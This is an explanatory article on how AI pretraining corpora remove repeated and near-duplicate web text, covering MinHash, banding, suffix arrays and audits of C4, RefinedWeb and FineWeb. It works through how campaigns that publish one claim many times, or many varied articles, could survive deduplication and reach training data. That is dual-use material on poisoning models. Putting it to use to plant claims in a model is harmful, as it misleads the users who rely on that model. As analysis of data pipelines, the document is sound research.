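# Near-duplicate removal in AI training data and the effect of publishing one text many times

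## How a web page becomes training text, and where repeated copies are removed

Deduplication is the removal of repeated text from a body of data before a language model trains on it. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text that comes mostly from the web. This text contains many repeats because newspapers reprint agency stories, shops paste one notice under every item they sell, and crawlers save the same page year after year. Most developers remove the bulk of these repeats before training, so if someone publishes a thousand copies of a text to influence a model, only one copy, or none, may reach training.

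How awkward this is depends on details that differ between developers. We can see them by following an invented article, which its publisher has placed on 100 websites, through real pipelines from web page to trained model.

### From the page to the corpus

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has kept a free archive of web pages since 2008. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 used filtered versions of it. The archive is divided into snapshots, each from a separate crawl of the web. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts.

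Even at that size, a snapshot is a sample. The crawler ranks domains by how closely links connect them to the rest of the web, fetches more pages from the high-ranking ones, and never copies a whole site. Site owners can also block it, as The New York Times and Facebook do for most or all of their pages. If few links point to the 100 sites, the crawler may pick up the article from only some of them. But the crawler also fetches pages again. According to Baack, about half of the addresses in each crawl have been fetched before, and in August 2026 the share was nearer two thirds, since only 0.7 billion addresses were new. An article that stays online at a well-linked site can therefore be captured many times over the years, and the archive may end up with fewer or more copies than were published.

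The crawler saves the page's HTML code, including its menus, advertisements and footers. An extraction program then tries to keep only the main text. If it removes everything around the article, copies from two sites become identical strings of characters. If it leaves in one site's list of related stories, the copies differ by a few words, and a test for identical text no longer matches them.

The quality filters come next, and most of them have nothing to do with copying. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full count. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. It dropped pages whose addresses were on spam or adult-content blocklists, pages with extreme lengths, too many symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion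 documents. The same article can pass on one host and fail on another, because blocklists go by address and the filters also assess leftover text around the article.

The team then removed repeats in three passes. Deleting exact copies of whole documents cut the pool by 67 percent, to 12.8 billion documents. Deleting near-duplicates, which share most of their wording, brought it to 9.8 billion. The team's example is a document copied across several domains with only the header or footer changed. The last pass cut long repeated passages out of the remaining documents, which removed 14 percent of the text but left 9.7 billion documents. These passes remove most copies of the article on 100 sites. Exact removal reduces 100 identical texts to one, and near-duplicate removal catches most of the versions that differ only in their masthead. It may miss some, because the team ran the near-duplicate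 pass separately within each of 32 shards of the corpus and so would not have compared near-copies in different shards.

In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will train on, and how often. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, raised the share of science and software, discarded weak pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix. So if the one copy left from the 100 is an average page, it has about a one in three chance of being used in training.

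The order of the stages varies. For *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted exact copies before any quality filtering, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The company Reflection did the same for its model Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), removing exact copies reduced 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion documents, and near-duplicate removal then cut 52.6 percent of the tokens in the technical and English-language parts. These totals combine re-crawls of one page with reprints on different sites, so they don't show how likely a reprinted article is to survive.

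### What counts as a repeat

A pipeline can look for repeats at several sizes, and each size catches different things.

Removing duplicates by web address takes the least computation. If the crawler saved a news page in March and again in April, only one copy is kept. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls this a common first step. It misses pages that are available at several addresses, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports a large number of duplicate pairs whose addresses differed only in the parameters at the end. It also removes none of the 100 copies, because each has a different address.

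The second unit of deduplication is the whole document. A press release that appears letter for letter on two newspapers' sites counts once, even though the addresses differ. To remove exact copies, the developer computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. To find near-duplicates, such as the same release under two different headlines, developers usually use MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of words two documents share. The developer decides which copy to keep, and the publisher has no say. The Olmo 3 team kept the copy with the latest crawl date, while Reflection ranked copies by source and quality.

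Developers can also remove repeated passages within documents. If two otherwise unrelated articles contain the same 60-word legal notice, the developer can cut the notice from one of them and leave the rest. A typical minimum length for a repeated passage is 50 tokens; the Olmo 3 team used 500 bytes and kept at least one occurrence of each passage. Beam's pipeline compares only whole documents.

The last unit of comparison is meaning. Two salary calculator pages for different American states, built from the same template but with different figures, count as repeats even though many of their word sequences differ. To find such pairs, a developer converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and compares the lists. Li and colleagues applied this method to the documents that remained after MinHash. They found clusters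 of hundreds of thousands of template pages, along with re-crawled pages whose small updates had put them just below the MinHash similarity threshold.

Matching by meaning makes a lot of mistakes, though. Li and colleagues checked pairs against labels from GPT-4o and found that, in the highest band of similarity, 37.5 percent of the pairs a simple cutoff would have treated as duplicates were not duplicates. A voting scheme, which deletes a document only when several close matches together support deletion, lowered the figure to 28 percent. Given these error rates, it is unsurprising that neither the Olmo 3 team nor Reflection included a meaning-based pass in its web pipeline for pretraining.

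### Why developers bother

The most obvious reason to remove repeated copies is to save computing time. Every token takes time to process, and the Olmo 3 team worked from earlier findings that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. A second reason is to limit memorization, the ability of a model to reproduce specific training text, which can expose private or copyrighted material. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) gives both efficiency and memorization as reasons for removing duplicates. A third reason is to prevent evaluation leakage. Developers test a model on material it should not have seen in training, and if the corpus contains a copy of a test passage, a good score may reflect memory instead of ability. Reflection uses a separate check to prevent this, deleting any training document that contains at least 30 percent of the distinct 13-token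 runs in a test sample.

### Four counts

"Volume" can mean four different numbers, and much confusion about publishing campaigns comes from mixing them up. The table gives illustrative figures for the invented article.

| Count | The article | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies published | 100 | The publisher's effort |
| Copies crawled | 90 captures from 30 sites | Links to the sites, blocked crawlers, repeat visits |
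| Copies left after deduplication | 1, or a few | The unit of removal, and how much of the corpus each pass covers |
| Exposures in training | 0 to 7 for each copy left | Quality score and topic weight at the mixing stage |

An exposure is one occasion on which a model trains on a given text. The maximum of seven in the table comes from *Olmo 3*. Reflection repeated its best English web pages only about twice, and its model trained on its English web text as a whole 1.51 times on average. For multilingual web text the average was 0.71, so the model never trained on some of the text the developers had kept. Both teams chose which pages to repeat based on quality, not on whether a page had been copied.

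Near-duplicate removal does not always reduce copies to one, and the exceptions affect the third and fourth counts. The best-known case is *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which removed near-duplicates separately within each of 96 snapshots, so one article can survive once per snapshot. Other datasets delete the copies but record how many there were. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor, uses duplication to decide which documents to repeat, a step it calls rehydration. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, includes an optional weight for each surviving document that rises with the number of its near-copies. The weight is capped because a very large cluster is taken as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

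The idea behind this is that people tend to copy things worth copying. The Olmo 3 team accepted that the number of duplicates is a weak signal of quality but discarded it anyway, preferring to add repetition back later using its own quality score. Some experimental evidence supports keeping the signal. In tests on an educational web corpus, *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 52.90 from keeping a variable number of copies of each repeated passage, against 52.14 from keeping exactly one. The difference is small and comes from a single corpus. Still, if the practice spreads, publishing a moderate number of copies would again help a publisher, because the surviving copy would get more weight.

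### Reciting, knowing and looking up

A publisher may want a model to memorize a text, so that it produces the second sentence when a user types the first. Albalak and colleagues cite experiments by Carlini and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues in which models memorized a text more thoroughly the more often it appeared in the training data. This effect was stronger in larger models.

The publisher may instead want the model to state the claim in its own words, for instance when someone asks how old the bridge is. This is factual acquisition, the ability to use a fact from training in wording that did not appear in the training text. A model that can complete the article's sentence may still be unable to answer the question, so researchers test the two abilities separately.

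The third aim is for a chatbot to find the article by live search. When a user asks a question, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, receives some pages and bases its answer on them. The article does not need to have been in a training corpus, so one published in the morning can appear in an answer that afternoon. Deduplicating training data affects recitation and the learning of facts, but it has no effect on live search, where the search engine's index and ranking determine which pages the chatbot reads. A chatbot with search switched on may repeat a publisher's claim even if its underlying model never trained on it, so the repetition does not show that the model learned the claim in training.

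### One text many times, or many texts once

In the example so far, all 100 websites carried the same article. This is a copy campaign, which produces many pages by republishing a text with little change. The Pravda network of pro-Russian news sites works largely this way. In a varied-text campaign, the publisher would instead commission 100 separate articles, each with its own wording, examples and structure, all giving 1931 as the year the bridge opened.

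Exact matching finds nothing to remove among 100 separately written articles, and MinHash finds little, because the articles share few runs of words. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system that learns to check factual claims, reports the same limit on a small scale. MinHash caught near-duplicate claims in its data but missed paraphrased ones, which made it necessary to compare embeddings as well. Full articles that reach the same conclusion through different arguments are harder to group than short paraphrased claims, which have little room to differ. They also resemble one another far less than the template pages and re-crawls that made up the redundancy Li and colleagues found by comparing meaning. A pipeline with a meaning-based pass might remove some of the articles in a varied-text campaign, but the pipelines behind Olmo 3 and Beam have no pass that would.

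Varied articles are at a disadvantage at the filters because each one has to pass separately, and a poorly written one adds nothing to the corpus. When a campaign publishes the same text on all 100 sites, only one copy has to pass, on whichever site the classifier scores highest.

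## C4 and the sentence repeated 61,036 times: how near-duplicates are found

Google researchers built C4, a corpus of about 360 million English web documents, to train a model called T5. They removed repeated text but missed a lot of it, as Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). One 61-word passage appeared verbatim 61,036 times in the training data. It reads like filler from a decorating website, opening with "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements, and follow the current trends" and later expressing the hope that readers will use the designs at their wedding. The same passage appeared 61 times in the validation data, which developers hold back to test the model.

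C4's builders had computed a fingerprint, or hash, of each paragraph and deleted paragraphs whose hashes matched. (Lee and colleagues describe the unit as a paragraph; *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes it as a span of three sentences.) Hashes match only if the whole unit is identical. The 61-word passage starts mid-sentence, with a lowercase letter. The text before it, presumably the name of each page's topic, must have varied, so the paragraphs had different hashes.

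RealNews is a corpus of 31 million news articles. Its builders hashed only the first 100 characters of each article and dropped any article whose hash had already come up. This rule kept two versions of a Reuters report on motorcycle sales in Southeast Asia. One begins with the dateline, "KUALA LUMPUR (Reuters)", and the other with a photo caption more than 100 characters long, so the second version's hash covered none of the text they share. The rule can also delete articles that are not duplicates, such as all but one instalment of a column that opens with the same introduction every week.

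Lee and colleagues replaced these rules with two searches. One scores how much wording two whole documents share, and the other looks for long passages repeated anywhere in the corpus, even when the text around them differs.

### Counting shared wording

The scoring method is older than language models. Andrei Broder worked it out at Digital Equipment Corporation, whose search engine AltaVista kept returning the same page under different addresses, and Broder set out the mathematics in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). He strips a document of formatting and capital letters and lists every run of a fixed number of consecutive words, which he calls shingles and most researchers now call n-grams. "A rose is a rose is a rose" contains five runs of four words, of which three are distinct. The similarity of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided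 by the number of distinct runs that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Broder called this resemblance. It is the same as Jaccard similarity and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

The similarity score depends a good deal on the length of the run. Broder compares the rose sentence with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". Counted in single words, the two share three of five, for a similarity of 0.60. In runs of three words they share three of seven, or 0.43. With short runs, documents can score high just by using the same vocabulary, but with long runs the words must also be in the same order. Changing one word alters every run that contains it, so long runs are also sensitive to small edits.

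Lee and colleagues used runs of five words, or 5-grams. Suppose a company publishes two 1,000-word pages from one template that differ only in every fiftieth word, which is a town or a price. Each page has about 1,000 runs, and each of the 20 changed words alters five of them. The pages therefore share 900 runs out of 1,100 distinct ones, a similarity of about 0.82. If two journalists each write 1,000 words on the same event and a tenth of their runs match, mostly names and stock phrases, they share 100 runs out of 1,900, a similarity of about 0.05.

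### Signatures and bands

Scoring one pair of documents is easy, but scoring every pair in a web corpus is hard because there are so many. In a companion paper, *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues estimated that 30 million pages would require about a quadrillion comparisons. C4 has twelve times as many documents and so roughly 150 times as many pairs.

MinHash avoids this by replacing each document with a short list of numbers. To get each number, the program runs every 5-gram in the document through a function that turns it into an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest result. It uses the same function for every document. The two template pages have 1,100 distinct 5-grams between them, and each is equally likely to get the smallest number. The pages have the same minimum only if that 5-gram is one of the 900 they share. So the chance that the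 minimums match is 900 in 1,100, which is the pages' Jaccard similarity.

One such comparison gives little information, so the program repeats it with many functions and estimates the similarity as the share of minimums that agree. The list of minimums is the document's signature. Broder's version used one function and kept its smallest values, and he thought 100 of them reasonable and 200 more than enough. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 functions because the next step required so many.

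Signatures are quick to compare, but there are too many pairs to compare them all, so the program uses locality-sensitive hashing to choose which pairs to compare. It cuts each signature of 9,000 numbers into 450 bands of 20 and combines the 20 numbers in each band into one key. It then groups documents by key, which takes little more than sorting. Two documents become a candidate pair if they have the same key in at least one band, and the program skips all other pairs. Broder and colleagues tried a forerunner of this method, called super shingles, in 1997 and found that it worked badly on short documents.

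The arithmetic is simple. If two documents have similarity s, the chance that all b numbers in one band agree is s^b. The chance that the band fails to match is 1 − s^b, and with r bands the chance that every one fails is (1 − s^b)^r. The chance that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

with b = 20 and r = 450 in the settings of Lee and colleagues.

| Similarity s | Chance that one given band matches | Chance that at least one of 450 matches |
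|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the journalists) | about 10⁻²⁶ | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.99 |
| 0.82 (the template pages) | 0.019 | 0.9998 |

Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course on data mining, plots the chance of a match against similarity as an S-shaped curve that stays close to zero for most of its length and then climbs steeply. Raising a similarity to the twentieth power makes a match in any one band very unlikely below about 0.7, and having 450 bands makes at least one match nearly certain above 0.8. The main text of *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes the same method as 20 bands of 450, while its appendix has 450 bands of 20. With the main text's numbers, even two documents with a similarity of 0.99 would match only about one time in five, so the appendix must be right.

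Later developers have mostly used far fewer functions, because 9,000 numbers per document take a lot of computation and storage. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on multilingual training data, uses 112 functions in 14 bands of 8. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), on a language model for manufacturing text, uses 20 bands of 20 to clean FineWeb data a second time. The formula gives quite different curves for the three settings.

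| Settings | Chance at s = 0.7 | At s = 0.8 | At s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match*: 14 bands of 8 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| *ManufactuBERT*: 20 bands of 20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.93 |

So two teams can both report that they ran MinHash and have done different things. Their scores aren't comparable either, since *Mix, MinHash, and Match* counts runs of five characters instead of five words. A changed word affects a much smaller part of the document, and the two template pages would score about 0.94. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model, uses 13-grams. If those are runs of words, the same pages would score about 0.59. Whether a template page counts as a near-duplicate depends on choices that a publisher can't see and that technical reports often describe in one line.

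### Checking the candidates

Some candidate pairs are accidents, and Lee and colleagues checked them all. They computed the true Jaccard similarity of each pair and dropped those below 0.8. For the rest they computed edit similarity. The edit distance between two documents is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and

EditSim(A, B) = 1 − EditDistance(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

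where |A| and |B| are the lengths in tokens. The pair had to score above 0.8 here as well. The template pages pass easily, because 20 substitutions in 1,000 words leave an edit similarity of 0.98.

The edit check detects differences that Jaccard similarity misses, because Jaccard similarity ignores where in a document a run appears. Broder's example is the pair of sequences a c a b a and a b a c a, which contain exactly the same two-letter runs and so have a Jaccard similarity of 1. Two of the five letters differ, so their edit similarity is only 0.6. The same problem arises with two pages that have the same paragraphs in a different order. Edit distance is slow to compute on long documents, so it is computed last and only for candidates.

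The published examples don't quite fit this procedure. Lee and colleagues illustrate near-duplicates in C4 with two pages advertising flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. Nine word edits turn one page into the other, so their edit similarity is 0.81 and they pass the edit-similarity check. But the text is so short that those nine edits change most of its 5-grams. The pages share only 19 of 66 5-grams, a Jaccard similarity of 0.29, and the formula gives less than one chance in 100 million that they would become candidates. They would also fail the Jaccard check. Lee and colleagues ran software that Google used for large production jobs, and it may have matched more loosely than the settings in the paper. A developer who copies those settings shouldn't expect to catch short templates like this one.

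Several teams skip some or all of the checks. The RefinedWeb team copied the settings of Lee and colleagues but deleted every candidate without checking it, because it had plenty of text and cared most about catching repeats. Going by the table above, it would have treated three in ten pairs with a similarity of 0.7 as duplicates. The team behind *Olmo 3* verified the Jaccard similarity of its web pages but not of its 160 million academic PDFs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection still finds candidates with MinHash and confirms them with token-level edit distance, as Lee and colleagues did. It skips the confirmation for some very long documents and highly repetitive groups, accepting some false matches in exchange for speed.

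### From pairs to clusters

The program then joins matching pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C are not much alike. Broder points out that resemblance is not transitive, since successive versions of a paper are roughly the same but version 100 may be far from version 1. The program can therefore remove a page even though the one it keeps reads quite differently.

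The largest clusters in RefinedWeb each span hundreds of thousands of documents, and most are worth removing: cookie notices, pages offering a domain name for sale, and a notice asking visitors to turn on JavaScript. But one consists of pages from the Metropolitan Opera's online shop that have different content and the same long footer. The footer made up most of the text, so the pages counted as copies of one another.

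News pages have the reverse problem, because the article is the same and its surroundings differ. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, describes a remedy for wire stories, which newspapers shorten, extend and surround with their own links. The method counts only runs of words that start with a very common word such as "the" or "for". These words are much more common in ordinary prose than in advertisements, so the score depends mostly on the article. None of the pipelines described here does this. They rely on the extraction program to remove the surroundings beforehand.

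Splitting a corpus before deduplicating it, as the Olmo 3 team did with its 32 shards, also leaves copies in. The RefinedWeb team split the crawls into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every snapshot, and deduplicated each part separately. This works well on boilerplate, because a cluster of 250,000 pages shrinks to at most 100, but much less well on the invented article on 100 websites. If its copies fell at random into the 100 parts, about 63 parts would contain at least one copy, and each would keep one. The team also removed pages whose addresses it had already kept from an earlier part, but this doesn't catch reprints on different sites. So RefinedWeb, which its developers describe as strictly deduplicated, could contain about 60 copies of a text published 100 times.

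### Repeated passages

Comparing whole documents works poorly when only part of a page repeats. If a ministry's 300-word statement appears in two otherwise different pages of 1,000 words each, the pages share 300 runs out of 1,700, a similarity of 0.18. Broder had defined a second measure for such cases, containment, which is the share of one document's runs that also occur in the other. Lee and colleagues instead searched for the repeated passage itself, a method called exact-substring deduplication. They reasoned that people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one is copying the other or both are quoting a common source, so a long verbatim match is good evidence of copying.

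The program finds matches by joining the whole corpus into one string and building a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the string, so the word "banana" has six: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. The suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order of the suffixes. For "banana" the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana, so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other. "Ana" and "anana" are neighbours and both begin with "ana", so "ana" must occur twice in "banana", at positions 4 and 2. The program reads once down the sorted list and records each pair of neighbours that share a long enough opening, so it doesn't have to compare every passage with every other. For C4, which is 350 gigabytes of text, the array was 1.5 terabytes and took less than 12 hours to build on a single 96-core machine.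 Removing the repeats took less than another hour.

Lee and colleagues set the minimum length at 50 tokens. Matches shorter than ten tokens are common in ordinary English. The researchers found no false positives when they read through 25-token matches, and they doubled that length to be safe. A campaign slogan or a single repeated sentence is usually shorter than 50 tokens, so the search misses it however often it occurs. The 61-word passage was long enough to be found.

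What happens to a match once the program has found it is a separate decision. Lee and colleagues cut the passage out of the document. The RefinedWeb team tested four treatments on small models, with and without MinHash beforehand:

| Treatment of a repeated passage | Average score without MinHash | With MinHash first |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the passage out | 47.24 | 47.11 |
| Mask it (the model reads it but does not learn to predict it) | 45.84 | 46.28 |
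| Drop the document if more than 20 percent of it repeats | 47.97 | 47.25 |
| Drop any document with a repeat | 47.77 | 47.86 |

The scores average three standard tests of language understanding. The model scored 43.51 with no deduplication and 46.57 with MinHash alone. Masking did worst, and the differences between the other three are so small that they could be noise. The team chose cutting, though it was concerned that this can leave sentence fragments behind. Dropping every document that contains a repeat can throw away a long page because of one quotation.

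Sources differ on how many copies remain. According to Lee and colleagues, when two documents share a passage, the program removes it from one of them. The RefinedWeb team ran the code that Lee and colleagues had released and reports that it removed every copy. This hardly affects the article on 100 websites, because MinHash runs first and leaves only one copy in each part of the corpus. But the ministry's statement appears in pages that are otherwise different, so MinHash keeps them all, and the passage search then deletes the statement from each one. If every copy is removed, a text that appears once in a part stays, but a text of 50 tokens or more that appears 50 times in different settings disappears. The Olmo 3 team avoided this by keeping at least one occurrence. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) cites Lee and colleagues for its substring matching but doesn't specify how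 many occurrences remain.

Lee and colleagues warn that bylines and credits often repeat word for word across documents, so the search may remove them and leave the content. A model would then learn a claim without learning who made it.

### What the cleaning found, and what it changed

Lee and colleagues ran both searches on C4, RealNews, the English part of a Wikipedia corpus called Wiki-40B, and LM1B, a benchmark of single sentences from news commentary.

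| Corpus | Documents that were near-duplicates | Tokens inside repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The figures for C4 and RealNews count duplicates that remained after the builders' own cleaning, so they aren't directly comparable with the far larger cuts that developers now report from raw crawls. RealNews has the most duplicates because agencies syndicate their stories and aggregator sites reprint them. LM1B has few repeated passages because nine in ten of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens, which is too short to match.

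Most clusters in C4 were small. About 1.8 million consisted of two documents, while 280 had more than 5,000 each and the largest had 250,933. Much of the text was machine-made, with only place names, product names or dates changing from page to page. The two searches overlapped heavily, since 77 percent of the documents that MinHash removed from C4 contained at least one repeated 50-token passage.

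To measure the effect, the researchers trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned copy. They generated 100,000 texts from each model with no prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.93 percent for the model trained on the original, 0.19 percent after near-duplicate removal and 0.14 percent after passage removal. This is the source of the common claim that deduplication cuts memorized output tenfold. After a second pass, the reduction was smaller, about sixfold for near-duplicate removal and ninefold for passage removal. Most of the text copied by the model trained on the original was advertising.

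The claim in the title, that deduplication makes models better, has weaker support. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model, sometimes better, with less training data. The RefinedWeb team later applied its own pipeline to four existing corpora and found that deduplication improved the average test scores of models trained on each of them, by 0.2 points for C4 and by 2.9 for a corpus whose builders had made deduplication optional. But the team also cites the developers of the Pythia models, who removed near-duplicates from a curated corpus called The Pile and saw little change. The benefit seems to be largest for the dirtiest data. *K2-V2* identifies the main benefit as control over repetition, which the Olmo 3 team also wanted. Lee and colleagues did not test whether deduplication hurts performance on tasks that depend on memory, such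 as answering factual questions without looking them up.

Cleaning the data reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it. When Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents that had duplicates, the model trained on the original data continued with the true text more than 40 percent of the time. The models trained on cleaned data did so far less often, but still more often than for documents that never had duplicates. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that even their thresholds were too lenient and had left some repeats in the data.

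## State media in FineWeb: one page saved in many crawls

A program can remove a copy of a text only if it compares that copy with another one. The number of surviving copies therefore depends on both the matching method and its scope, the set of documents the program searches together. RefinedWeb's builders deduplicated their corpus in 100 separate parts, which could leave dozens of copies of one reprinted article. Other builders deduplicate each crawl snapshot separately, and a recent audit of state-run news sites shows how much repetition that leaves.

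### 118 million articles at 58 million addresses

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied how much state media there is in the text that language models train on. State media are outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, and they range from the BBC to the Russian broadcaster RT. The researchers matched outlets listed in the State Media Monitor database to 1,183 web addresses. They then extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb, for English, and FineWeb2, for other languages, rather than crawling the sites themselves. Both are existing training corpora from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

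Many of the 118 million articles are repeat copies of pages saved in more than one Common Crawl snapshot. When the researchers kept only one article per web address, 58 million remained. Nearly all the removed articles were in English.

| Part of WorldStateMedia | Articles | Distinct addresses | Articles per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, from FineWeb | 79 million | 21 million | 3.8 |
| Other languages, from FineWeb2 | 39 million | 37 million | 1.05 |
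| Total | 118 million | 58 million | 2.0 |

The researchers examined 3,000 articles whose URLs appeared more than once. The text was identical in 59 percent of cases, and the rest had small differences in headers, footers or page layout. The extra English articles are therefore almost all repeat saves of the same text rather than updated versions.

Li and colleagues use both totals. They treat 118 million as the right number for studying training, because a model trained on all of both corpora reads that many articles, and 58 million as the right number for a search database, where repeated pages are useless. The choice of total can change the picture of a country's output. The audit counts 8.26 million Russian pages in English and 6.22 million in other languages, but the English figure counts the same page several times, while the other figure includes few repeats. If Russian pages repeat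 at the average rates in the table, they come to about 2.2 million distinct addresses in English and 5.9 million in other languages. In that case, the audit's counts make the output look more aimed at foreigners than it is.

### Why only the English half shrinks

The researchers attribute the repeats to FineWeb's builders removing duplicates one snapshot at a time, and say that their dataset inherits this. That explains the English half but can't explain the other half, where a page saved in ten snapshots should also have left up to ten copies.

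The explanation is in *FineWeb2*, which used the same MinHash settings as FineWeb but compared documents "globally per language", across all 96 snapshots at once. A Turkish news page captured in 2016 and again in 2019 therefore counted as a duplicate, while an English page with the same history did not. The two corpora come from the same archive and largely the same team, so comparing them is about as close to a controlled experiment as published data allow. The comparison is still imperfect because the English corpus runs about a year longer, to mid-2025, and Common Crawl may revisit English sites more often.

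FineWeb2 still has about two million articles whose addresses appear more than once. Some are presumably pages that changed too much between crawls for MinHash to match them, and others are near-duplicates that it missed.

Deduplication runs separately for each language, so if a broadcaster publishes one story in 30 languages, all 30 versions can stay in the dataset. MinHash would not match the translations even if they were compared, since they share almost no wording.

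### Removing repeats by address

Li and colleagues reached 58 million by URL deduplication, keeping only the version of each page that Common Crawl saved last. This works well for news articles, which change little after publication except for corrections, but badly for home pages and live blogs. For example, it deletes a broadcaster's 2014 home page if there is a copy from 2024, even though the two have little in common.

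A developer also has to decide when two addresses count as the same. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes a test of the method that converted addresses to lower case before comparing them. This matches addresses that differ only in capital letters, but it also merges different pages on servers that use capitals to tell them apart.

URL deduplication removed 71.5 percent of the tokens in FineWeb, after the team had already removed near-duplicates within each snapshot. It removed 73 percent of the articles in the English half of WorldStateMedia. The first figure is a share of tokens and the second a share of articles, and they cover slightly different snapshots, but they are close enough to suggest that state media pages repeat about as often as other pages in the corpus.

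The 58 million addresses may hold fewer than 58 million different articles, since each state newspaper that prints an agency report or a government script publishes it at its own address. FineWeb's cleaning makes this harder to see, because its builders kept one document at random from each cluster of near-duplicates in each snapshot. If ten newspapers carry a report, the surviving copy may come from one paper's site in the first snapshot and from another's in the next. A later pass that removes repeated addresses would keep both copies. And if the random choice falls on a private newspaper that reprinted the report, an audit that searches by site won't count it as state media.

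### One stable page and 150 mirror sites

The published procedures suggest that an article can gain more copies in the dataset by staying online for years than by appearing on many sites at once, though no one has tested this directly. Suppose one publisher puts an article on a single site and leaves it there for years, and another puts it on 150 mirror sites, which are separate sites with the same content. Within one snapshot, near-duplicate removal tends to reduce the 150 copies to one. Another copy survives only if it matches none of the other 149. But the program never compares pages across snapshots, so the first publisher's page can survive once for every snapshot that includes it.

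The table below assumes that every copy matches and passes the quality filters, so the figures are tidier than real ones would be.

| Publication | Pages saved | Left after near-duplicate removal per snapshot | Left after that and URL deduplication | Left after global near-duplicate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, saved in 20 snapshots | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 mirrors, each saved once in the same snapshot | 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
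| 150 mirrors, each saved in 20 snapshots | 3,000 | 20 | about 19 | 1 |

A corpus like FineWeb keeps 20 copies from the single stable page but only one from the 150 short-lived mirrors. Long-lived mirrors do no better than the single page. The last row shows 19 copies because survivors are chosen at random. Twenty draws from 150 addresses produce few repeats, so URL deduplication removes almost nothing.

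Twenty snapshots is a generous assumption, since the English average in WorldStateMedia is 3.8 articles per address and many pages must have only one. An address collects copies only while the crawler can reach it. In the audit, the share of English state media pages from outlets whose editorial line the government controls rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year; with the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. They attribute the steep rise from late 2024 mostly to publishers that began to refuse web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Articles from outlets that now block crawlers stay in the older snapshots but gain no new copies, while articles from the remaining outlets can still gain them.

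State media as a whole still make up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each snapshot. The share is far larger in some smaller languages, and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages come from state outlets. Repeated captures can't explain the Uyghur figure, because FineWeb2 removes repeats across snapshots.

### Why the FineWeb team stopped at the snapshot

FineWeb's builders left the repeats in deliberately. They had assumed that removing duplicates across the whole corpus would give better models, and they tried that first, on about 36 trillion tokens that had passed basic filters. Starting with the newest snapshot and working back to the oldest, from 2013, they deleted any page that matched one already kept. This left 4 trillion tokens, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90 percent of their text.

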